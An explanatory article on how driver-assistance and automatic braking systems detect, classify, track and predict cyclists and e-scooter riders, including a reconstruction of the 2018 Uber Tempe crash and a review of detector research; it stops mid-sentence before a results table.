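# How driver assistance and automatic braking detect and anticipate cyclists and scooter riders

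## How automatic braking works and why riders differ from pedestrians

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a vehicle's brakes when a collision looks imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. It is one form of driver assistance, which includes systems that warn, brake or steer while a human driver remains responsible. Carmakers first built AEB to prevent collisions between cars, and later extended it to pedestrians and cyclists. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, began testing AEB for cyclists in 2018, according to Haus's *Effectiveness of Automatic Emergency Braking for Protection of Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2021).

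Vulnerable road users are people in traffic without a vehicle body around them, including pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders and motorcyclists. Some authors define the group more narrowly (Haus counts only pedestrians and cyclists). Motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1,105 cyclists in 2022 and injured 46,195, according to *The crash reduction potential of automatic emergency braking systems*. On European roads, 1,880 cyclists died in 2021, and Li, Kovaceva and Dozza (2023), in *Modeling collision avoidance maneuvers for micromobility vehicles*, describe the yearly number as stable over a decade.

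An e-scooter is a small electric scooter that its rider stands on. Seated motor scooters and mopeds belong with motorcycles. "Rider" below means a person on a bicycle, e-scooter or similar light vehicle, but not a motorcyclist.

### From sensor to brakes

A forward collision warning normally comes before any automatic braking. In the sequence Haus describes, the system alerts the driver, then strengthens the driver's braking, and finally brakes by itself if the driver does nothing. Drivers take from half a second to almost two seconds to react to a warning. At 50 km/h a car covers between 7 and 28 m in that time, so when a rider appears late the system has to do most of the braking.

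Automatic braking begins with sensors. A camera records shape and colour, from which software can tell a bicycle from a litter bin, but it needs light and measures distance only indirectly. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the delay of the echo to measure distance and the shift in its frequency to measure closing speed, but it measures sideways position less precisely. Lidar works similarly with laser pulses, and each echo becomes a point in three dimensions. Haus gives a range of 100 to 150 m for newer radars, which work at 76 to 78 GHz, when detecting small objects. For her calculations on cyclists riding along the road, she assumed only 40 m because cameras and poor conditions shorten the range.

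Detection means finding an object, and classification means identifying what type of object it is. The two can run separately. The research vehicle in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) uses a neural network to find a fixed list of object types in the lidar points. A second, older method removes the ground points and groups the rest into clusters without classifying them. The software then merges the two results, so an object outside the network's list still stays in the merged results as an unlabeled cluster.

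*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) proposes braking without identifying the obstacle. Radar would locate it, and the camera would check only that small part of the image. The prototype braked in every staged threat but also raised a false alarm in all three sessions without a threat, so it scored the same as a system that always brakes. The experiment therefore gives little support for leaving out classification, and the way riders move, described below, is another reason to keep it.

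Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a common method in which an algorithm pairs the centres of the clusters in one lidar scan with those in the next. Each object keeps an identifier, and its change in position gives its speed and direction. A track can break when an object is hidden. In one near-crash video that Haus examined, a cyclist on a crosswalk disappeared behind a stopped truck for about 1.5 seconds and reappeared 1.1 seconds before the point of closest approach. Many braking systems of that time could not maintain a track through a gap that long.

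Prediction extends the track into the future, in the simplest case by assuming that speed and direction stay the same. Most braking decisions then use time to collision:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines time to collision as the time left before impact if the car and the test target keep their current speeds. A test target is a soft dummy on a moving platform, built to look like a person or vehicle to cameras and radar. Suppose a car at 50 km/h is 20 m behind a cyclist doing 15 km/h. The closing speed is 35 km/h, or 9.7 m/s, so the time to collision is 2.1 seconds. For a rider coming from the side, the calculation uses the car's own speed and its distance to the point where the two paths cross. The result is meaningful only if the rider will reach that point at the same moment, so the software has to predict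 when both the car and the rider will get there.

The decision to brake also depends on where the car is going. *SAFERad* (2025), a method for judging which radar points matter for safety, uses speed and steering to calculate the strip of road the car is about to cover, called the driving tube. A point gets more weight if it lies in or near the tube, if the possible impact is fast and if little time remains to observe it. The corridor system of 2026 instead discards every lidar return outside the corridor the car is about to sweep, and outputs a yes or no to hard braking.

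Designers usually want some confirmation before the system brakes, since false activation (braking when no collision was coming) annoys drivers and may lead them to switch the system off. *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a simulation study of roadside sensors, required a person to appear in three consecutive frames before it counted a detection. At 20 frames a second, this adds a delay of a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m.

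The final step is braking. Haus modelled a deceleration of 0.8 g (7.8 m/s²) on a dry road and half that on a wet one, with the braking force building up over about a quarter of a second. Human drivers seldom brake this hard. In 61 crashes and near-crashes with cyclists, recorded by cameras in volunteers' cars, the drivers' median peak deceleration was 0.25 g.

### How pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders move

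In the American and Swedish measurements that Haus cites, pedestrians move at 0.6 to 2.4 m/s (roughly 2 to 9 km/h), depending on their age and how much they are hurrying. She used 5.2 m/s (19 km/h) for a typical cyclist crossing a junction without stopping and about 3.7 m/s (13 km/h) for one turning left. Both e-scooters that Li and colleagues tested had a top speed of 25 km/h, which is also the legal limit in Austria, according to *Watch Out E-scooter Coming Through* (2025).

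Two experiments at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg measured how riders speed up, brake and swerve. In *How do different micro-mobility vehicles affect longitudinal control*, Dozza, Li and colleagues (2023) had 34 people ride a bicycle, with and without its electric motor, and a light e-scooter of the kind people buy for themselves. They accelerated from a standstill, and braked from speeds of 17 to 20 km/h either comfortably, as hard as possible before a line, or on a sudden command. Li and colleagues added a larger, rental-type e-scooter and had 36 people ride towards a cardboard car and avoid it by braking or steering.

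| | Bicycle | Electric bicycle | Light e-scooter | Rental e-scooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard acceleration, m/s² (Dozza and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.70 | – |
| Braking on sudden command, m/s² (Dozza and colleagues) | 3.60 | 3.66 | 2.23 | – |
| Hard braking before the cardboard car, m/s² (Li and colleagues) | 3.93 | 4.24 | 2.92 | 4.04 |
| Speed when that braking began, km/h (Li and colleagues) | 18.9 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 23.5 |
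| Riders' rating of stability, out of 7 (Li and colleagues) | 5.36 | 5.42 | 3.39 | 4.64 |

The two braking rows are not directly comparable, because Dozza and colleagues give the average over the whole stop and Li and colleagues give the peak of a fitted curve. In both rows, the light e-scooter braked least hard. The average figures imply that a bicycle needs about 4.3 m to stop from 20 km/h and the light e-scooter 6.9 m. These distances exclude the rider's response time, which was also longer on the e-scooter. When asked to stop before a line, e-scooter riders overshot it in 61% of trials, compared with 14% on the unassisted bicycle. The rental model braked about as hard as the bicycle but from a higher speed, and took longer to stop.

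Li and colleagues found no significant difference between bicycles and e-scooters in how far riders swerved to the side. Nobody hit the cardboard car while steering, whereas six riders hit it while braking hard on an e-scooter. They suggest that an e-scooter rider may often do better to swerve. If a driver-assistance system predicts that an endangered e-scooter rider will slow down in a straight line, that prediction may therefore be wrong. Even riders told to brake in a straight line drifted about half a metre sideways on average.

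Researchers disagree about how stable an e-scooter is in itself. Li and colleagues cite one mathematical analysis that found it unstable at every speed and another that found a range of speeds at which it steadies itself. The light model has wheels of about 8 inches, compared with 28 inches on the bicycle. In British trials, TRL's *In-Depth Investigation of E-Scooter Performance* found that riders could mount a 40 mm obstacle without losing their balance, but that with higher obstacles much depended on the rider's skill.

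These figures bear on prediction in a way that is easy to miss. Haus calls the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists "notoriously unpredictable", while Dozza and colleagues conclude that the trajectories of riders can be predicted reliably. The two statements concern different moments. Nobody outside the rider's head knows whether a cyclist approaching a junction will stop, but once the braking starts it follows a regular curve. Dozza and colleagues fitted it with a constant deceleration. Li and colleagues prefer an arctangent,

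speed = a · arctan(b · t + c) + d,

where t is time and the four letters a to d are constants fitted to each stop, because real braking builds up gradually and then fades. For comfortable braking on the electric bicycle the arctangent gives a stop lasting 4.8 seconds and the constant deceleration one of 3.3 seconds. A car that used the simpler formula would expect the rider to come to rest too soon. A curve with four adjustable constants will nearly always fit better than a line with two, though, and Li and colleagues say their model still needs validation. Both experiments also took place on an empty track with mostly young adults. What they do establish is that the constants differ between vehicles, so the software has to know which vehicle it is dealing with before it can say where the rider will stop.

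E-scooter riders are hard to distinguish from pedestrians because they have much the same upright outline, with a thin stem and a low deck as the main visible difference. *Risk assessment and mitigation of e-scooter crashes with naturalistic driving data* (Prabu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 500 encounters between cars and e-scooters, partly using a classifier trained to separate e-scooter riders from other people in similar surroundings. A cyclist has a more distinctive shape from the side, long and low with two large wheels, but a narrow one from behind.

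Position on the road is a weaker clue for riders than for pedestrians. Cyclists ride on the carriageway like vehicles or on the pavement like pedestrians, and may switch between the two. E-scooter riders are more likely than cyclists to weave through people on foot, according to research that *Watch Out E-scooter Coming Through* reviews. Where there are no bicycle lanes, e-scooter riders end up among cars and pedestrians, as *Impact of Road Infrastructure and Traffic Scenarios on E-scooterists' Riding* (2024) observed.

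### A rider crossing in front of a car at 50 km/h

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 4.2 m if its system takes 0.3 seconds to start braking after deciding to brake. It covers another 10.7 m while slowing to a stop at 9 m/s², for a total of about 15 m. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 1.07 seconds, so the system must decide to brake at least that long before the predicted impact to stop short of the rider.

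In 1.07 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers 1.5 m, a cyclist at 15 km/h covers 4.5 m and an e-scooter rider at 20 km/h covers about 6 m. Those are their distances from the point of impact at the last possible moment. If the car is 1.8 m wide and would hit them with the middle of its front, the pedestrian is then 0.6 m from the car's path, or one step, while the cyclist is 3.6 m from it and the e-scooter rider about 5 m.

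A system that reacts to people in the car's path or right beside it will be only slightly late for the pedestrian, but this approach fails for riders. The 2026 corridor system discards lidar returns from outside the path, so it would have no record of this cyclist when it had to brake. It serves as a near-field backstop for an automated vehicle, which can make such a collision less severe but cannot prevent it. To avoid the collision, a system must predict the movement of someone who is not yet in the car's way.

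The prediction can be wrong because the rider may still stop. At the braking rates that Dozza and colleagues measured, a cyclist at 15 km/h needs 2.4 m to stop after a sudden command, plus the distance covered while responding. With 3.6 m left, a cyclist whose hands are already on the brakes can stop short of the car. A comfortable stop takes 5.8 m, so a cyclist who meant to stop gently would already be slowing down. A track that shows no slowing is therefore some evidence of danger. The light e-scooter at 20 km/h needs 6.9 m even when braking hard, which is more than the 5 m available, so its rider can only swerve or rely on the car to brake.

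A car does not always have to stop, since slowing down until the rider has passed may be enough. Haus left this possibility out when she applied a braking model to 78 frontal collisions with cyclists in Michigan, and she used the speed limit because the cars' actual speeds were unknown. The best settings avoided half of the collisions. Systems that began to brake less than one second before impact avoided none, which agrees with the arithmetic, since at 40 km/h, a common limit in that sample, a car with her braking values must start braking about 0.84 seconds before impact to stop in time, even without any delay. None of the settings avoided the four collisions on wet roads. With her wet-road braking of 0.4 g, the system in the example above would have to trigger braking 2.1 seconds before impact, when the cyclist was still 8.6 m from the point of impact.

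### Bearing and field of view

The same geometry determines where a sensor has to point. Let car and rider approach at a right angle and reach the crossing point together. At any time t before the impact, the car is (car speed × t) away from that point and the rider is (rider speed × t) away from it. The angle between the car's direction of travel and the line to the rider therefore satisfies

tan(angle) = rider speed ÷ car speed.

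The time has dropped out, so the angle stays the same all the way to the impact. Someone on a collision course grows larger in the image but hardly moves across it. The angle depends on the two speeds alone, and it widens as the car slows down:

| Car speed | Pedestrian at 5 km/h | Cyclist at 15 km/h | E-scooter rider at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6° | 17° | 22° |
| 30 km/h | 9° | 27° | 34° |
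| 20 km/h | 14° | 37° | 45° |
| 10 km/h | 27° | 56° | 63° |

Slow cars therefore need the widest field of view, the total angle that a sensor covers. They need little range, since a car at 20 km/h with the same brakes and delay can stop in 3.4 m. A camera behind the windscreen can have a slightly narrower field of view because it sits a metre or two behind the front bumper. For the e-scooter rider at 20 km/h, 1.5 m of setback reduces the angle at the last moment for braking from 45° to 35°. But the rider must be in view well before then for the software to build up a track, and the setback makes less difference when the rider is further away.

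Early systems did not cover these angles. *Verification of the Cyclist-AEB testing system (CATS)* (2016), by TNO, the Dutch research organisation that helped develop Europe's cyclist tests, simulated one sensor covering 24° to each side and another covering 45°. By the formula, the 24° sensor misses a 15 km/h cyclist on a collision course whenever the car is travelling below about 34 km/h. The cameras that recorded Haus's 61 events covered about 34° to each side, and crossing cyclists often came into view only shortly before the closest point. The Japanese supplier DENSO later widened one of its cameras to 128° (64° to each side) so that cars could detect crossing bicycles at low speed. DENSO adds that a wider view takes in more objects that pose no threat, which the software must then filter out.

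Some production cars can still have trouble detecting a pedestrian or cyclist who moves fast. A Kia owner's manual, in its chapter *Driving your vehicle*, lists "is moving very quickly" among the conditions that can impair detection.

### Crossing and parallel paths

All of this concerns crossing paths, in which the rider moves across the car's direction of travel. On parallel paths, the rider and the car move along the same line, usually with the rider ahead. Euro NCAP tests both. Its cyclist target crosses from either side, sometimes from behind an obstruction, or rides ahead of the car in the same direction. In another test, the car turns across the path of an oncoming cyclist. In the American data that Haus analysed, crossing crashes were more common, but the largest group of fatal crashes involved a driver overtaking a cyclist. Fatal crashes more often happened away from junctions, where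 she suggests cars were probably going faster.

The time available to react also differs. In Haus's 61 events, the cyclists were in the camera's view for an average of 2.2 seconds before the closest point. In 51% of the events, the cyclist was visible on the road for less than one second. That share falls to 31% when time visible on the pavement or at the roadside is included. A system can therefore gain time by tracking riders before they enter the road, but it must also track many people who never enter it.

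On a parallel path, the rider is almost straight ahead, so a narrow field of view is enough. The car also only has to slow to the rider's speed. Behind a cyclist doing 15 km/h, the example car, travelling at 50 km/h, must decide to brake 0.84 seconds before impact, when the gap is about 8 m. At 90 km/h, it must decide 1.46 seconds before impact, when the gap is 30 m. If the sensors pick up the cyclist at 40 m, the range Haus assumed, a car at 90 km/h has less than half a second to detect, classify and track the rider before it must decide.

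## The 2018 Tempe crash: misclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle

Detecting a person early helps only if the software then predicts their path. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a main road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber test vehicle travelling at 72 km/h detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A car at that speed can stop in time if it starts braking fully when it is about 1.4 seconds away, but the vehicle hit her at 63 km/h and killed her.

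The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV on which Uber was testing its own automated driving system, with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system drove, while an operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

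### The last six seconds

The NTSB drew up this timeline from the vehicle's own data. "Other" was the class for objects that the software could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed, km/h | Class | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her, as a new object |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary | New class, no history |
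| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the SUV's | Same class, so history counts |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary | New class, no history |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Same class, so history counts |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Software plans to steer around her on the right |
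| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The SUV slowed slightly before the impact because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

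The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would cross. As a result, 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer the SUV around her on the right, although she was walking from left to right. The plan could only work if she stood still.

### How the software lost her path

Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its assumed goal and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on how the software classified the object. The software normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's way. A pedestrian had no set goal either, except near a crosswalk. The software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only while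 it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a background document from the same investigation, explains that when the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's history to predict its path and treated it as a new object with no past movement. The software changed Herzberg's class at least five times after the lidar detected her, or more if every switch between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact is counted.

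The resets do not explain everything. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified her as a bicycle. At walking pace she would have moved nearly 2 m sideways in that time, almost half the width of a lane, yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The assumption that bicycles follow lanes seems to have outweighed the movement the sensors measured. The NTSB does not explain how the software weighed the two, but a longer history might not have been enough without also changing the goals.

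### What a continuous track would have shown

A tracker that matches detections by position alone can keep the same track when an object's classification changes. The published measurements are enough to roughly estimate what that track would have shown.

Herzberg was about 3.0 m from the kerb of the central median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6.0 m from that kerb, going by the widths of the road and its lanes. Her speed across the road was therefore

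(6.0 m − 3.0 m) ÷ (5.6 s − 3.9 s) ≈ 1.8 m/s,

a brisk walk. The SUV was then 74 m from the point of impact, or 3.7 seconds away at its current speed. In 3.7 seconds she would walk another 6.5 m and be 12.5 m from the kerb. The SUV's lane ran from 10.2 to 14.3 m, so this simple forecast places her close to the middle of the lane as the SUV arrives.

The rest of the timeline is consistent with this. The same calculation puts her at 10.3 m, just over the lane line, 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software registered her as partly in the SUV's lane.

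A track based on two approximate positions is crude, and a 15% error in her speed would shift her predicted position by a metre. She might also have stopped to let the SUV pass. But the SUV still had time to respond despite this uncertainty. Stopping within 74 m required an average deceleration of 2.7 m/s² (0.28 g), not much more than the median peak of 0.25 g among the drivers in Haus's recordings. The SUV could have started slowing gently and braked harder if she kept walking.

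### The one-second delay

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than Uber's software allowed. The software capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s² per second. When a hazard required braking beyond these limits, the software withheld all emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the system did not alert her that the delay had begun.

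Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because it was worried about false activation. After the delay, the software braked hard only if doing so within its limits would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 m from Herzberg when the delay began. Tempe police calculated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. If it had braked that hard immediately, it would have almost stopped by the point of impact, and she might have walked clear in the extra time. Removing only the delay would have helped far less, because deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The SUV would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h.

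The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying braking might be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining that delay with not braking once a collision had become unavoidable, because this left the response entirely to the operator.

### Volvo's own braking system

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and AEB that could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize commands from two systems.

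Volvo later simulated what its system would have done. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, based on video of the crash, and assumed that the driver did nothing. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The SUV avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

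These results are probably optimistic. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, the system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 69 km/h, but the SUV was travelling at about 70 km/h when the simulated braking began. In the three remaining collisions, the SUV must have lost more than 50 km/h before impact, although the stated maximum reduction for a pedestrian was 45 km/h.

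A physical test supports the claim better. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove a standard XC90 of the same model year at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's system, which began braking late and needed no long forecast, would therefore probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

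### Uber's changes and later designs

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking could stay on.

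Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. The simulated system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing, and began to brake with more than 4 seconds still left before that time. The software included other changes, so the result does not show how much the retained history contributed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, on a single loop in Pittsburgh.

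Some later designs separate tracking from classification. *SDVTracker*, by Gautam, Meyer and colleagues, matches detections of pedestrians and cyclists to existing tracks by shape, position and motion, without using the class. It runs three motion models together, for standing still, moving at constant velocity and accelerating, and combines them according to its confidence in each. The average error in pedestrians' velocity was 0.13 m/s, which would shift a forecast of Herzberg's position by about half a metre over 3.7 seconds. The published results cover pedestrians and cyclists but not objects whose class switches between vehicle and bicycle.

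Software also needs to track objects it cannot classify. In a 2021 patent application from Uber's driverless-car unit, *Systems and Methods for Detecting Actors with Respect to an Autonomous Vehicle*, Sen, Fagg and colleagues propose a second perception system that groups the leftover lidar points and tracks each group's motion. Aurora (2021), a developer of driverless vehicles, described software that tracks moving objects it does not recognise and predicts their paths. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) still describes a separate layer for unknown objects. All three sources are companies' accounts of their own designs and give no error rates.

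Other trackers still use the class when matching objects, because ignoring it can cause errors. *Multiple Object Detection and Tracking in Panoramic Videos for Cycling Safety Analysis* (2024) started from a tracker that ignored the class and sometimes confused different kinds of road user passing close to each other. The modified version matches only objects of the same or a similar class, such as bicycles and motorcycles. *Easy-Poly* (Zhang and Lin, 2025) also uses the class in matching.

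The Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, part of an open-source system for automated vehicles, runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model at the same time, so a track can survive a change between those two classes. By default, however, it allows matches only within three groups: unknown objects, larger vehicles, and pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles together. The classes assigned to Herzberg in 2018 came from all three groups, so with these settings each change of class would have prevented a match with her existing track. That track would last another second without a match, so it might have resumed if the class changed back quickly. The tracker also estimates the velocity of unknown objects but leaves it out of the output by default.

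Tracking systems can still change an object's class while following it. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) tested a roadside system that assigned the right class to 47 of 48 tracks, judged by the class each track held for most of its length. The system classed the remaining one, a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, as a pedestrian because a cyclist seen head-on is about as wide as a pedestrian. Another track passed through several classes as the object's measured size grew. The paper proposes choosing the most probable class over the whole track, which is possible only if the system keeps the same track when the class changes.

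A system can also lose track of a person it has classified correctly for a long time. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another car had hit first. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the robotaxi had tracked her for 36 seconds but dropped the track 2.0 seconds before impact and detected her only intermittently afterward.

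## Recognising e-scooter riders

The main risk with e-scooter riders is that software may put them in the wrong class, because they have the outline of a standing pedestrian but move at a cyclist's speed. The software can then predict the wrong path even if it keeps the same class for as long as it tracks the rider.

### A walking-speed forecast for a rider at 20 km/h

Suppose an e-scooter rider at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) is about to cross in front of the car from the earlier example, which is travelling at 50 km/h. Two seconds before impact, the rider is 11 m from the point where the paths cross. If the software assumes a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s), it predicts that this person will cover less than 3 m in that time and still be more than 8 m away when the car arrives. At t seconds before impact, the error in the forecast is

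(5.6 − 1.4) × t = 4.2 × t metres.

The car is 1.8 m wide, so the forecast places the rider in front of it only when the error drops below 0.9 m, about 0.2 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the system has to decide 1.07 seconds before impact. Adding a one-metre safety margin on each side of the car brings the decision forward only to 0.45 seconds before impact, which is still too late.

Real systems are seldom this crude, because they track people and measure their speed. Speed also helps identify the class, since an upright figure moving steadily at 20 km/h is almost certainly not walking. But when the software has just started tracking someone, it has few positions from which to measure speed, so it relies more on its assumptions about the class. Even a correct speed does not show how quickly the person can stop. If a system holds back from braking because pedestrians often stop at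 the kerb, it will do the same for an e-scooter rider it mistakes for a pedestrian, even when the rider can no longer stop there.

### Training and scoring a detector

To train a camera-based detector, people first draw a rectangle around each road user in thousands of images and label it with a class. Training then adjusts a neural network until its rectangles and labels come close to the human ones. Researchers usually start with a network already trained on COCO, a general photograph collection with 80 object classes, and train it further on traffic images. Many use the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors, which are fast because they predict all the rectangles and classes in a single pass.

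Scoring compares the detector's rectangles with the human ones in images that it did not see in training. The measure of overlap is

overlap = area that both rectangles share ÷ total area that the two cover.

A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and its rectangle overlaps the true one by at least 0.5, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. This is harder to achieve for narrow shapes. If a rider fills a rectangle 60 pixels wide and the detector places its own 15 pixels too far to the side, the overlap drops to 0.6.

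Two ratios follow from the count of correct detections:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all riders present

Each detection comes with a confidence score. Accepting less confident detections raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off for one class by averaging precision over different levels of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over all classes. Some researchers require an overlap of 0.5, while others use a much stricter method that averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The best detector tested in *Detection of Micromobility Vehicles in Urban Traffic Videos* (Sabri, Djilali and colleagues, 2024) scored 0.694 by the first method and 0.386 by the second, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

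None of these measures takes account of time. Missing a rider in one frame out of ten may lower AP by the same amount as missing the rider in ten frames in a row. Isolated misses matter little if the tracking bridges the gap, but ten consecutive misses can be fatal.

A detector can report only the classes it was trained on. COCO has a class for people but none for e-scooters, so a YOLO detector trained on it labels e-scooter riders as "person". Some traffic datasets also group riders with pedestrians, according to Rasch and Pai's *MicroVision* (2026). Test scores then don't reveal the problem, because the test data also labels riders as "person". Leaving riders unlabelled can be worse, because training then usually treats every detection of a rider as a mistake.

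Rasch and Pai label a rider and e-scooter together as one object, an "e-scooterist", even when the rider is waiting at a traffic light. They label someone pushing a vehicle as two objects, a pedestrian and a vehicle. Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, would have been labelled as a pedestrian next to a bicycle. One of their detectors labelled such cases correctly but sometimes also detected a cyclist who was not there.

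### What the detection experiments found

*Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) was an early attempt to separate e-scooter riders from pedestrians. It used images of 83 encounters, collected by a car with six cameras. A YOLO detector first draws a rectangle around every person. The software then triples the rectangle's width and extends it downwards by a quarter to take in any e-scooter, and a second network classifies the person as riding one or not.

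The second network was trained on 18,948 cut-out images, half of them showing riders, and correctly classified 91% of 2,497 cut-outs from another day. The complete system did less well, identifying 127 of the 171 riders in 276 full images, a recall of 0.74. It labelled 13 riders as pedestrians and missed the other 31 altogether, many of them far away, so missed detections were a bigger problem than confusion with pedestrians. The first step still detected 82% of riders but only 63% of pedestrians, which suggests that riders were not especially hard to find. However, the test images came from only 12 encounters, so many of the 171 riders must be repeated views of the same people.

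Few of those riders were partly hidden. Occlusion, when another object blocks the sensors' view, is a particular problem with e-scooters because the parts that identify them are close to the ground. Behind a parked car, only a rider's head and shoulders may be visible, just as with a pedestrian. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, assembled 1,130 test images, 543 of e-scooter riders and 587 of pedestrians and cyclists, with between 0 and 99% of the person hidden. In many images, they pasted an object over the rider.

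On these images, the two-step system was right only 43.9% of the time. Gilroy and colleagues replaced both networks and changed how the software enlarges the rectangle. If the rectangle is less than 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, the person's legs are probably hidden, so the software extends the rectangle further down. Accuracy rose to 59.9%. The paper reports this as a 15.93% improvement, but the figure is in percentage points. The result is still modest because about half the images show e-scooter riders, so guessing would be right about half the time for anyone the first step finds.

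Accuracy generally fell as more of the rider was hidden. One of the alternative networks recognised a larger share of riders who were more than 60% hidden, but it also mistook more pedestrians and cyclists for e-scooter riders. Gilroy and colleagues warn that such mistakes could make a vehicle brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind.

In the largest comparison of detectors, *Performance Evaluation of Real-Time Object Detection for Electric Scooters*, Chen, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested 22 versions of YOLO on 2,013 images with 11,011 labelled objects in 11 classes. The images came from camera glasses worn on an e-scooter ride in Charlottesville, Virginia. They show what an e-scooter user sees, so the results are less relevant to recognising e-scooter riders than the title suggests. With a required overlap of 0.5, mAP ranged from 0.274 to 0.868. Newer versions were not always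 better. A small YOLOv5 model had the top score, while the best YOLOv8 model reached 0.818.

Only five of the 2,160 objects in the test images were scooters. Chen and colleagues give results by class for two detectors, which scored 0.604 and 0.493 on scooters. The better one found three of the five, and one more detection would have raised its recall from 0.6 to 0.8. The overall score of 0.868 mostly reflects cars, buses, traffic lights and other objects. Chen and colleagues also split their images at random, so similar frames from the same stretch of video could appear in both the training and test sets.

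Combining several video frames might help detect riders who are blurred or briefly hidden. Sabri and colleagues gathered 105 online videos of bicycles, skateboards and e-scooters, and combined information from neighbouring frames after correcting for movement. By the stricter measure, AP for bicycles rose from 0.392 with YOLOv8 to 0.450, but AP for e-scooters rose only from 0.467 to 0.476. Processing time increased from 34 to 330 milliseconds per frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 m in 330 milliseconds. The method also uses later frames, which a car would have to wait for. For automatic braking, these delays outweigh the small gain in detecting e-scooters.

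The newest results are much better. Over a full year, Rasch and Pai recorded traffic in Gothenburg while walking, cycling and riding an e-scooter. Their dataset has 8,706 images from 1,984 scenes, with 17,032 pedestrians, 4,772 cyclists and 5,091 e-scooter riders. They kept all images of a scene in the same set, which avoids the problem of similar frames in training and testing. The best of three detectors was RF-DETR, which uses a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to each other. Its AP by the stricter measure was:

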